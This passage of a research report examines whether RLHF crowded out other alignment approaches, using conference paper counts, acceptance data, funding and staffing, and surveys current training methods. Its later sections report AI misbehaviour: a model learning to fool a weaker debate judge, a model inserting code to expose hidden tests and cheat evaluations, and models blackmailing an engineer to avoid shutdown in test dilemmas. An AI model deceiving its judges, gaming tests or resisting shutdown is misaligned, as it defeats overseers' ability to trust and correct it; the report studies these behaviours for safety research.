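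Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling presumably all fall under scalable oversight. Process supervision could fall under scalable oversight or alignment training, or outside safety if the abstract mentions only mathematics scores. Silva's count has no separate topic for assistance games, the clearest substitute for RLHF, so it cannot show whether RLHF displaced them. It does include agent foundations, the other approach that RLHF seemed most likely to crowd out.

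### Dilution and crowding out

The number of agent foundations papers at the conferences hardly changed between 2020 and 2025, while the rest of safety research grew. Agent foundations made up 17.6 per cent of the 34 safety papers accepted in 2020 and 0.6 per cent of the 1,282 accepted in 2025, which works out to 6 papers and 8 papers. The total for all six years is 37, so the four years in between had 23, or just under 6 a year. Silva writes that agent foundations "almost disappeared" from safety research, but only its share of the papers fell.

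An approach whose share falls only because others grow faster has been diluted. The 2025 share of agent foundations, as a fraction of its 2020 share, is

(8/6)/(1,282/34) = 1.33/37.7 = 0.035.

The approach's share fell to about a twenty-eighth of its earlier level, although its number of papers rose by a third. The growth of the field accounts for the whole fall. Interpretability and closely related work also lost share, going from 55.9 to 32.5 per cent of safety papers, but the number of these papers rose from 19 to about 417, so few people would say that RLHF had crowded this work out.

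Whether agent foundations was crowded out as well as diluted depends on how much it would otherwise have grown. There are several possible comparisons with the 8 papers of 2025:

| Assumption about agent foundations since 2020 | Papers expected in 2025 |
|---|---|
| It stayed the same size | 6 |
| It grew as fast as the ten conferences | 17 |
| It grew as fast as safety research | 226 |

The figure of 226 is an unfair target. Silva links the growth of red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards to the spread of chat models, so much of it might not have happened without RLHF. It is more reasonable to assume growth at the same rate as the conferences, which leaves a shortfall of nine papers. One or two productive research groups could account for that shortfall by changing subject or publishing elsewhere.

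Even this shortfall is uncertain because the 2020 figures are small. Silva marks the shares for any year with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable. If three of the six papers from 2020 belonged under another safety topic, the starting share would be about 9 per cent. If the number of papers had then grown at the same rate as the conferences, there would have been about 9 in 2025, almost exactly the actual number.

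The number of papers on scalable oversight clearly grew. Silva reports that the groups containing red-teaming, alignment training, safeguards and evaluations together rose from 18 to 60 per cent of safety papers. Subtracting those groups, as well as interpretability and agent foundations, leaves about 3 papers in 2020 and 88 in 2025. These cover scalable oversight, multi-agent safety and governance. Multi-agent safety and governance had only 47 papers in all six years, so scalable oversight must have had between 35 and 90 papers in 2025, compared with at most 3 in 2020.

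This pattern fits the prediction that RLHF would do less harm to methods that share its components than to agent foundations. But it would also appear if newcomers preferred to work with language models, regardless of how those models were trained. Agent foundations would then have stayed small because it does not use language models, and RLHF would matter only to the extent that it made these models popular.

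RLHF papers probably did not take conference places away from other approaches. The ten conferences accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, a 2025 analysis of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), reports that the acceptance rate stayed fairly steady between 30 and 40 per cent from 2017 to 2025, so the number of accepted papers rose with submissions. RLHF could still have attracted researchers who would otherwise have written about something else.

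### Other counts and what they call safety

Other studies define safety so differently that their totals are hard to compare with Silva's. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences. They searched for keywords and had a language model check the matches. By their keywords, 2,874 papers were purely about safety. The data lack the 2025 papers from two of the largest conferences, so they are a poor guide to the most recent growth.

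Their definition of safety includes robustness and explainability, most of which Silva puts in a separate class. Silva found 1,882 of their safety papers in the newer collection and had classified only 27 per cent of them as safety, 31 per cent as reliability and 32 per cent as general machine learning. The two studies agreed much more on ethics, at 81 per cent. Under the broader definition, agent foundations would have made up a smaller share of safety research from the start, and its fall would look smaller.

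Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted papers from five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They found 1,178 on safety and reliability, and report that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models. Their alignment category also covers deception, power-seeking and reward hacking, and would probably include a paper on debate, so this trend does not show that RLHF displaced other work.

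For most institutions, they took papers from OpenAlex, a public database, and kept only those whose title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "transformer" or "generative model". They counted all the research on Anthropic's and OpenAI's own websites. The search terms used for the other institutions would exclude most work on agent foundations, as well as work on assistance games that uses no language model. The main InstructGPT paper also seems to be missing from their data, although it had about 13,000 citations. Their figures can show what companies published about generative AI, but not how the alternatives to RLHF fared.

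*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examines what kinds of evidence alignment papers provide. The planned study will sample at least 30 papers from four areas: RLHF, red-teaming, interpretability and robustness. Navaie chose these areas in advance, so the sample cannot show how common each one is. It also leaves out scalable oversight and agent foundations.

In a pilot study of ten papers, none cited an independent check of its main claim. All four papers on red-teaming and robustness reported worst-case or adversarial results, while none of the six on RLHF and interpretability did. If conferences accept work on RLHF without such results, reviewers may give work on debate little credit for trying to catch rare but serious errors. The pilot cannot establish this because it has only four RLHF papers and Navaie coded all ten papers alone.

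| Study | Safety papers | What counts as safety | Where RLHF belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva | 2,182 | Work on highly capable systems | Alignment training, or outside safety |
| Roytburg and Miller | 2,874 | Also robustness and explainability | No separate category |
| Strauss and colleagues | 1,178 | Safety and reliability of generative AI, including ethics and privacy | Alignment, together with deception and reward hacking |
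| Navaie | 10 in the pilot | Papers from four chosen areas | A category of its own |

### Rejected papers

Researchers need rejected papers as well as accepted ones to find out whether reviewers treat some approaches more harshly than others, but most conferences keep rejected papers private. NeurIPS, one of the largest, publishes reviews of rejected papers only if the authors agree. For 2024, researchers could find about 4,562 accepted papers with public reviews but only 268 rejected ones, although the conference rejected roughly four papers for each one it accepted.

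ICLR publishes its rejected submissions along with their reviews and scores. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to compare acceptance rates by topic for 50,289 submissions from 2021 to 2026. The conference accepted 30.4 per cent overall. Across 146 topics, the rate ranged from 18.3 per cent for recognition to 46.0 per cent for radiance fields, a way of building three-dimensional scenes from images.

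Some topics may attract better papers, so Xu and colleagues also compared papers with the same average score. Among 2026 submissions that scored about 5 out of 10, acceptance rates typically differed by 6 percentage points between two topics. A paper's topic helped predict its acceptance even after the researchers accounted for its score and year.

In 2026, the average acceptance rate was 32.5 per cent for ten fast-growing topics, such as language-model agents, and 24.6 per cent for ten established topics that were growing slowly or shrinking. The two groups had nearly the same median scores. If fast-growing topics also have this advantage within safety research, it would have helped RLHF while RLHF was spreading, and later scalable oversight, but not agent foundations. However, Xu and colleagues do not discuss these approaches as separate topics. They also cannot tell whether decision-makers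 favour fashionable topics or see merits not reflected in the scores.

### How to test acceptance by approach

No one seems to have published an analysis of ICLR's decisions by approach to safety, but the records would allow one. A language model could sort all the submissions by approach without seeing the decisions. People would then check a random sample, including papers the model had placed outside safety, because many RLHF papers may be there.

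The researchers would also have to decide how to treat withdrawn papers. ICLR (2026) reports that the conference received 19,525 submissions that year, accepted 5,355 and rejected 8,408, while authors withdrew 5,042. It accepted 27.4 per cent of all submissions but 38.9 per cent of those that received a decision. Authors often withdraw after poor reviews, so leaving out withdrawn papers would overstate the acceptance rate of any approach whose authors tend to withdraw before a decision.

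A fairer comparison would use papers with similar scores. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) selects 10,416 ICLR submissions close to the score at which acceptance and rejection are equally likely, of which the conference accepted 4,922. Researchers could check whether ICLR accepts borderline papers on debate less often than those on RLHF. They would still have to adjust for small differences in score, because the chance of acceptance rises from about 12 per cent at the bottom of this range to 86 per cent at the top.

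This comparison would reveal favouritism only in the final decision. It would miss bias in the reviewers' scores, such as unfairly low scores for debate papers, because it relies on those scores being correct. To check for that bias, researchers could have specialists in several approaches rescore a sample of papers without seeing the authors' names or the first reviews.

The small number of papers is a bigger obstacle. If the usual acceptance rate is 30 per cent and the rate for one approach is 20 per cent, a study would need about 150 submissions on that approach to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. ICLR published about 15 per cent of the papers in Silva's collection. If it also published 15 per cent of those on scalable oversight, it accepted about 17 in six years, which suggests about 55 submissions. The same calculation gives about 18 submissions for agent foundations.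 There may be enough submissions to study scalable oversight in a few years, but a study of agent foundations would probably detect only an extreme difference.

Even complete records would leave out papers that researchers never submitted. Suppose researchers write 100 papers on RLHF, submit them all and have 30 accepted. Others write 20 papers on agent foundations, submit only the six that look most like ordinary machine learning, and have two accepted. The acceptance rate for agent foundations is slightly higher, at 33 per cent, but only 10 per cent of the papers written reach the conference, compared with 30 per cent for RLHF. Comparing conference papers with drafts that researchers posted online would reveal part of this gap, but would miss projects that people never started because they expected a rejection.

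### Forums and company websites

Much alignment research appears outside conferences. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and warned that it had left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which some safety researchers use as central forums for discussion. The review defined safety very broadly, and the most common risk it found was noisy or unusual data. The least common was undesirable behaviour by AI systems, which includes research on whether a system would let people correct it, a typical subject in agent foundations.

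Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh went beyond peer-reviewed work in a later study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). They explain that no peer-reviewed conference deals only with AI safety and that new results often appear first as preprints or blog posts, so they added papers from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Some important work on debate also came out this way, including Barnes and Christiano's 2020 account of tangled arguments and Anthropic's 2023 progress update.

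Silva's count therefore probably misses a larger share of the work on agent foundations and debate than of the work on red-teaming, which fits easily into a conference paper with a benchmark. It is less clear why researchers use the forums. They may expect conference reviewers to reject work without experiments, which would be a real barrier, or they may want quick comments from the people who know the subject best. Counting forum posts would not settle this, and posts range from short notes to full papers.

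Companies also publish some work only on their own websites. Strauss and colleagues had to collect Anthropic's papers from its website because OpenAlex contained none. They also found signs that the institutions they studied published less research on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023. The drop was especially steep at Google DeepMind, which may be holding back results for competitive reasons. Companies have the most reason to withhold methods that improve their products, so conference papers may also understate the amount of work on RLHF.

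## What grants and laboratory staffing show about the share of each approach

Grants and jobs are more direct evidence than papers of whether RLHF took resources from other approaches. The main private funders do not seem to have favoured RLHF. They have mostly left it to the companies that use it, and since 2023 several have deliberately funded alternatives. There are more signs that safety research has narrowed inside the companies, but the public evidence for this is mostly accounts from former employees.

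### Who pays for safety research

Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes from one organisation. In a newsletter, Coefficient Giving (2025) announced that it had dropped its old name, Open Philanthropy, that November. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares it with other funders:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | 226 | $1B |
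| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | Not listed | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 89 | $30M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | Not listed | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | $20M |
| Manifund | $6M | 234 | $6M |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | None | $250M |

Many of these figures are estimates, and some money may appear twice because funders give to each other. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 74 per cent of the 2025 money in the table and 57 per cent of the money expected in 2026. If its staff undervalued an approach, researchers would therefore have had few other places to seek funding for it in 2025, and have somewhat more now.

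Coefficient Giving and Manifund, an online platform for small grants, made almost the same number of grants in 2025, but the average grant was about $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving and $26,000 at Manifund. A lone theorist who needs a few months' pay is therefore likely to depend on different funders than a group that trains large models.

The Long-Term Future Fund also gives small grants, from $5,000 to $200,000, to individuals and new projects. Such grants suit agent foundations, which needs little besides people's time. The bulletin puts the fund's giving at about $3 million, less than in the past, and describes the fund as in transition. The fund has not published a report on its payouts for a long time, so outsiders cannot tell whether theorists have lost money because of the drop in giving.

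The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits for AI, liability laws, off-switches, safety specifications, and controls built into hardware. Most of these have little to do with how developers train a model, so they favour neither RLHF nor its rivals.

*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), by Coefficient Giving's head of grantmaking in those two areas, gives separate totals for technical safety, security and training new people. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to this work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. That would be about six times the 2024 total, so an approach would receive less money than in 2024 only if its share fell by more than about five-sixths.

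Coefficient Giving says that staff time limits its grants more than money does. If so, proposals compete mainly for assessors' time, and a larger budget would not remove that competition.

### What Open Philanthropy paid for in 2024

In 2024, Open Philanthropy gave more money to testing what models can do than to any way of overseeing them. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found $28 million in technical safety grants that year, of which 68 per cent, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks. The other $9 million went to interpretability, robustness, forecasting and everything else. Grants outside evaluation had fallen significantly. The analysis took a few hours and mostly relied on the grants' names, so it probably misclassified some of them.

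Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* gives a higher figure, roughly $25 million, for benchmarks that measure AI agents' abilities. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts the total for technical alignment and oversight in the same year at about $12 million. (Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder.) The counts use different categories and perhaps different dates, but in all of them oversight received much less than evaluation.

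Most of the evaluation grants came from a special call for benchmarks. If something crowded out oversight research at Open Philanthropy in 2024, that call is a more likely cause than RLHF. RLHF may have contributed indirectly, because useful chatbots made it more urgent to find out what models could do, but any other method that made them useful would have had the same effect.

AI companies also funded outside evaluation. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up a fund of over $10 million in late 2023. Its purposes include supporting independent, standardised tests of models' abilities and safety.

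### The 2025 request for proposals

In Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), the funder offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical research in 21 areas. It marked eight areas as favourites and set a high bar for three others. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP*, a longer guide to the same call, explains what it wanted in each area. The approaches to oversight fared differently:

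| Approach | Treatment in the 2025 request |
|---|---|
| RLHF | No area for improving it, but several for studying its failures |
| Debate and other scalable oversight | Part of a favourite area |
| Interpretability and transparency | Seven areas, with one favourite and one high bar |
| Agent foundations | Possible, with a high bar |
| Assistance games | No area |

Open Philanthropy wrote that sufficiently capable systems could subvert RLHF by exploiting errors in the reward or deceiving the people who supervise them. It asked for research on how models learn to exploit human raters' mistakes. Projects that only showed a flaw in a learned reward model did not qualify, although such flaws are a practical problem for any company using RLHF.

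In at least one area, Open Philanthropy explicitly avoided funding work that companies would do anyway. It wanted small models that do more of their reasoning in writing, and required proposals to go beyond what commercial researchers already had reason to do. The same policy would explain why it left improvements to RLHF to the companies, though it did not give this as its reason.

Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to test existing debate methods assuming that some of the AI systems were secretly trying to sabotage their developers. It also invited new ways to correct human judges' mistakes that would still work when models are trained against those corrections. This supports the earlier argument that RLHF's weaknesses give funders a reason to support methods that complement it.

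Open Philanthropy also tried to keep interpretability research from concentrating on a small part of the possible work. Many researchers were making small improvements to sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into simpler parts, so Open Philanthropy said it was more likely to fund substantially different techniques.

Open Philanthropy offered planning grants of three or six months for entirely new research programmes, but set a high bar for full proposals. It preferred proposals for very different ways of training AI to have some chance of using computing power as efficiently as ordinary language models, though it would still consider less efficient ideas if they offered a new perspective on the main risks. This preference becomes harder to satisfy as companies improve the standard method. It is more of a problem for assistance games than for debate, which can use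 ordinary language models.

### Why theory had a higher bar

Open Philanthropy set a high bar for funding research into the nature of agency, which includes much of agent foundations, because it thought the topic's intellectual appeal had been "out of proportion to its tractability" and that its own staff might not be able to recognise useful proposals.

The two reasons support different explanations. If theorists have made little progress despite having enough support, agent foundations may not be ready. If the funder cannot tell good proposals from bad ones, agent foundations could lose funding regardless of its merits. That problem can reinforce itself, because when an approach wins few grants, few people train in it and become able to assess later proposals. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its whole list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew.

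Open Philanthropy was still open to theoretical work. One of its eight favourite topics was estimating how often a model will do something too rare to find by testing, which it recommended to researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds. It also invited theories of what neural networks tend to learn. However, it wanted theorists to check their claims against real networks, and it preferred experiments wherever they could answer the question. These criteria put agent foundations at a disadvantage because most of that research does not depend on how anyone builds AI today.

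Supporters of more theoretical work have complained about the result. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* concluded that very few of the 2024 grants funded work aimed directly at making AI systems aligned, controllable or safe by construction. Resolution, a nonprofit that began work on alignment theory in 2026, wrote that the field had no large organisation devoted to theory and that small groups had not managed to change how companies train their largest models. Neither complaint shows that funders rejected good theoretical proposals, since they may have received few.

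In the discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post, a reader asked why five well-known safety groups still needed money if Coefficient Giving had so much. Coefficient Giving staff replied that a group may be waiting for staff to review it, may want to depend less on one funder, or may have uses for the money that are good but not good enough to fund. None of the five was a theory group, so a shortage of money does not necessarily mean that a funder is prejudiced against a group's methods.

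According to the same post, Coefficient Giving had closed a call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time finding founders for organisations they thought should exist. This could help a neglected approach if someone on the staff believes in it, but otherwise its supporters have lost one way to make their case.

### OpenAI's grants for new methods

In December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI offered outside researchers $10 million to find ways of aligning systems more capable than people. OpenAI wrote in *Superalignment Fast Grants* that it used RLHF to make its current systems safe, but that superhuman systems would raise fundamentally different problems. Aschenbrenner (2023), who had helped to set up the programme, wrote under the same title that RLHF worked well for current models but that new approaches were needed.

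The programme's research areas included scalable oversight, interpretability and weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of how a capable model behaves after learning from a less capable supervisor. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could receive grants of $100,000 to $2 million. According to *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation, so OpenAI contributed no more than $5 million.

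These grants are evidence against a simple version of lock-in. OpenAI, the company that had gained most from RLHF, publicly told researchers that RLHF would not be enough and gave this as a reason to fund other methods. But the programme was tiny compared with OpenAI's own spending, and most of its topics could fit into the training of language models. Neither assistance games nor agent foundations was among its three main directions.

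### The UK's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, came closer to deliberately funding neglected approaches. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. When it announced the priorities, UK AISI wrote that it had chosen areas it thought the safety community underrated. Many of the questions concerned debate and other forms of scalable oversight, an emphasis UK AISI attributed to its own alignment team's interests, so familiarity influenced this list too, this time in favour of debate.

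UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so at most 7.5 per cent of applications succeeded. The total budget had risen to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project.

UK AISI describes three of the winning projects, none of which is meant to improve RLHF. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. A group led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is applying the theory of rules and incentives to the control of AI. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training procedure whose results should be easier to predict.

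Some of the funding for this variety of approaches comes from AI companies. The UK government's February 2026 press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that OpenAI pledged £5.6 million. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said the field needed independent teams that test different assumptions and approaches. Anthropic and Microsoft also joined the coalition.

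The funding may not last. The February press release promised a second round that summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later announced that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. If the 60 projects stop when their grants end, it will be hard to tell whether the ideas failed or the funding ended too soon.

Other government programmes show less about oversight methods. The Alignment Project's first budget was about a quarter of the £59 million that ARIA, another UK research agency, had announced a year earlier for its Safeguarded AI programme. UK AISI announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each under *Strengthening AI Resilience*, but these were meant to protect infrastructure and social systems, not to improve model training. The US National Science Foundation supported the Minecraft assistant with only one grant.

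### A large sponsor for debate and theory

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant to Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to work on several of RLHF's complements and rivals. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, helped develop both RLHF and debate. Resolution was founded that June, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is certain and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the group needs. The whole grant is about 13 times Transformer's figure for Open Philanthropy's spending on alignment and oversight in 2024.

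Resolution hopes to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. The research areas it is considering include debate, amplification, theories of how neural networks learn, and game theory, under which it lists agent foundations. Its founders expect some ideas from agent foundations to be useful in training ordinary language models. If so, agent foundations would become a technical complement to RLHF rather than a competitor for its researchers. The founders have not settled the list of areas, and the directors they hire will influence it.

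Irving and the other directors will choose the projects, which makes up for Coefficient Giving's lack of expertise in theory. Coefficient Giving also gave $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The two grants total $170 million, slightly more than Coefficient Giving committed to all technical safety, security and training in 2024.

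Resolution is the kind of sponsor that Liebowitz and Margolis would expect to appear if people could see that a neglected option was valuable. It appeared eight years after the first paper on debate. Its founders explain the timing by AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming, which lets them automate part of the research, and by the growth of philanthropic funding. The first reason fits the view that the methods were not ready. The second suggests that a lack of money had also held them back, but it does not suggest that RLHF caused the shortage.

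A modest early grant helped make Resolution possible. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that four people used the platform in August 2023 to give $143,000 to Timaeus, a new group that studies how neural networks learn. Timaeus later became part of Resolution. The grant started a theoretical programme that kept growing, contrary to what strong lock-in would predict. However, Manifund was raising money and picked this grant as a success, and many similar grants may have produced nothing lasting.

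More money for theory can also create new competition for staff. Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may be recruiting the same people as other new organisations. If it hires a theorist away from a smaller group, the amount of theoretical work does not increase, at least until others have learned the necessary skills.

### Company laboratories

Companies control staff, computing power and access to the most capable models, so their choices could narrow research even if outside funders support many approaches. Resolution says most safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", and that most of these rely purely on experiments. It warns that people who join a company to pursue a different approach find it hard to resist more urgent work.

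Irving has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, so this claim is informed. But Resolution made it while explaining why it should exist as a separate organisation, and it gives no numbers. It also blames urgency and a preference for experiments, not RLHF in particular. No large AI company seems to publish a count of its safety staff by method that would confirm or contradict the claim.

OpenAI's Superalignment team, which ran the 2023 grants, is the best-known case of a company team set up to go beyond RLHF. OpenAI formed it in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. He then joined Anthropic to continue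 similar work.

The researchers had the approval of a rich company and still had trouble getting what they needed. They were probably competing with new models and products in general, since RLHF uses little computing power compared with training a large model from scratch. Commercial pressure therefore explains the team's difficulties better than researchers' attachment to RLHF does. After the team ended, its members could still take their skills to other employers.

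Companies continued some work on the alternatives. Anthropic was training models to debate in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its large debate experiment in 2026. Independent groups would have struggled to run that experiment without comparable access to models. Resolution expects companies to withhold some of their newest models from outsiders for long periods, and thinks independent groups may need expensive security before they can use them. It wants to be large partly so that several research programmes can share that cost.

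To the extent that RLHF made the companies valuable, it may eventually help pay for other approaches. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is expected to give $250 million for AI safety and related work in 2026, and Resolution expects more philanthropic money after Anthropic's stock-market launch. It is too early to say how much of this money will go to oversight methods, because the foundation's interests also include biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

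### Training programmes

Coefficient Giving reported in its review of 2024 that MATS, a mentoring programme it supports, was training more than 100 prospective safety researchers a year. Graduates of MATS and similar programmes had contributed to interpretability, evaluations and research on loss of control. Coefficient Giving did not say how many had worked on debate, assistance games or agent foundations.

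The number of mentors limits how many people can learn each approach. Suppose a programme has 50 mentors who take two trainees each, and two of the mentors work on agent foundations. Only four of the 100 trainees can then learn it from a specialist, even if 20 want to. The number of places can grow if some of those four later become mentors, but only slowly. A funder could speed this up by paying for more mentors in agent foundations.

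OpenAI's 2023 programme tried to influence newcomers directly by offering graduate students a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. The money gave students a reason to learn about scalable oversight or interpretability before their universities had many specialists in either. Resolution, by contrast, does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and its founders worry that this could reduce opportunities for young researchers.

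Funders also train future grantmakers. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes junior positions in which trainees help investigate proposals and plan new organisations. Coefficient Giving's technical team made over $150 million in grants in 2025, so even a few trainees with a background in theory could ease the shortage of expertise that Open Philanthropy described that year. If the trainees all come from the most popular research areas, the bias towards familiar topics will continue.

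### What funders do not publish

Few funders publish rejected applications or divide their totals by approach, so outsiders usually cannot calculate the success rate of proposals on debate or agent foundations. Suppose that 12 of the Alignment Project's 60 grants went to debate. If 80 of the 800 applications were about debate, 15 per cent of them succeeded, compared with under 7 per cent of the others. If 240 were about debate, only 5 per cent succeeded, compared with nearly 9 per cent of the others. A list of grants alone therefore cannot show whether the funder favoured debate or was harder on it.

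Funders could release the number of applications for each approach and reviewers' average scores without naming applicants. Companies could release how much staff and computing power they assign to each approach. These figures would still not count researchers who were discouraged from applying for an approach. Open Philanthropy advised anyone considering more than one area to avoid the three with a high bar, so some researchers interested in agency probably proposed something else.

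## What developers use to train and oversee models now

By 2026, developers had changed their training methods a good deal, whereas lock-in would likely have kept them dependent on RLHF even for tasks on which another method had done better. Human comparisons are still part of training, but AI models now make some of the judgements, and computer programs check the answers to many maths and coding tasks. Anthropic also trains its models on explanations of why they should behave in certain ways. Companies seldom publish how much each method contributes to a finished model, so outsiders cannot measure their relative contributions.

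### Replacing the human judge or the reward model

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model reads two answers and a written principle, such as a rule against helping people commit violence, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Its choices train a reward model, as people's choices do in RLHF. Anthropic introduced this method in 2022 and called its list of principles a constitution. Developers can change which answers the model favours by editing the principles instead of retraining a large group of raters, and they can collect far more comparisons than they could from people.

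The results of AI feedback depend on how good the AI judge is. Dung and Mai know of no demonstration that it works when the judge is much weaker than the model in training. Google DeepMind's 2026 debate experiment suggests why this matters, since the model soon learned to fool its weaker judge when trained without debate.

Direct preference optimisation, which researchers at Stanford University introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. It starts from RLHF's usual penalty for drifting, under which the best model multiplies the starting odds of output A against output B by exp((r_A - r_B)/β). Turning this around gives the difference in scores from the odds:

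r_A - r_B = β × ln(new odds/starting odds)

Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + (starting odds/new odds)^β).

The model's own probabilities replace the reward model. Suppose that β is 0.5 and the starting model is equally likely to write A or B. If training makes A four times as likely as B, the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5), or two-thirds, that a person prefers A. Training adjusts the model until such predictions fit the recorded comparisons. Developers no longer have to train a reward model or run reinforcement learning, but the method still learns from somebody's comparisons and repeats the mistakes in them.

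Training with automatically checkable rewards is no longer preference-based, because nobody has to say which answer is better. Instead, a program compares the model's answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. In one common version, the model tries the same problem several times, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes the two right attempts more likely, in proportion to 0.75, and the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to 0.25, because those are the differences between their rewards and the average.

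Such rewards work only where a reliable check exists. No program can establish whether advice about a divorce is wise, and even in coding, a model can pass the tests without doing the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation by the research group METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its early submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. The model's rate of cheating was the highest METR had recorded for a public model in that test setup.

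The spread of automatic rewards is evidence against a narrow kind of lock-in, where developers stay with the type of reward they already use. Developers already had raters, reward models and experienced RLHF teams, and they still adopted a different reward for tasks where it worked. But the change was fairly easy because both methods use reinforcement learning on the same kind of model, just as convolutional networks and transformers ran on the same chips. It is only weak evidence of whether developers would adopt a method that required them to rebuild their training.

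### Training on the reasons for good behaviour

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4, then Anthropic's main model family, did this, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in its safety training. Most of that training was ordinary RLHF data from chats, with no examples of a model using tools to carry out a task. This had been enough for models that people mostly used as chatbots, but not for models that act more independently.

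Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI system declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Choosing the examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well. The researchers think the preference model poorly captured how an AI system should behave in such situations.

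Researchers then produced new examples in which the AI system discussed its values and the ethics of the situation before declining. They got these by adding instructions to the prompt, which they removed before training. The rate fell to about 3 per cent, although the AI system took the same action in both sets of examples. The result was similar when they limited every set to 8,000 examples, so the amount of data does not explain it.

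In another set of examples, the user faced the dilemma rather than the AI system. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule and asked for advice, and the AI system gave a careful answer. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this material worked as well as 85 million tokens of the dilemmas, lowering the rate to about 1 per cent. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent.

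Anthropic also trains models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In one experiment, the documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

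These are a company's tests of its own models, and the dilemmas are artificial. Kutasov and colleagues show that such tests can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never used blackmail, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The results with the advice examples are more convincing because those examples don't resemble the test. The model trained on them also did best in a broader assessment of misbehaviour.

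Anthropic has made its constitution more important to training over time. In *Claude's Constitution*, it calls the document the final authority on Claude's character and says all other guidance and training should agree with it. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that the earlier version focused on explicit principles, while the new one relies more on judgement in particular situations.

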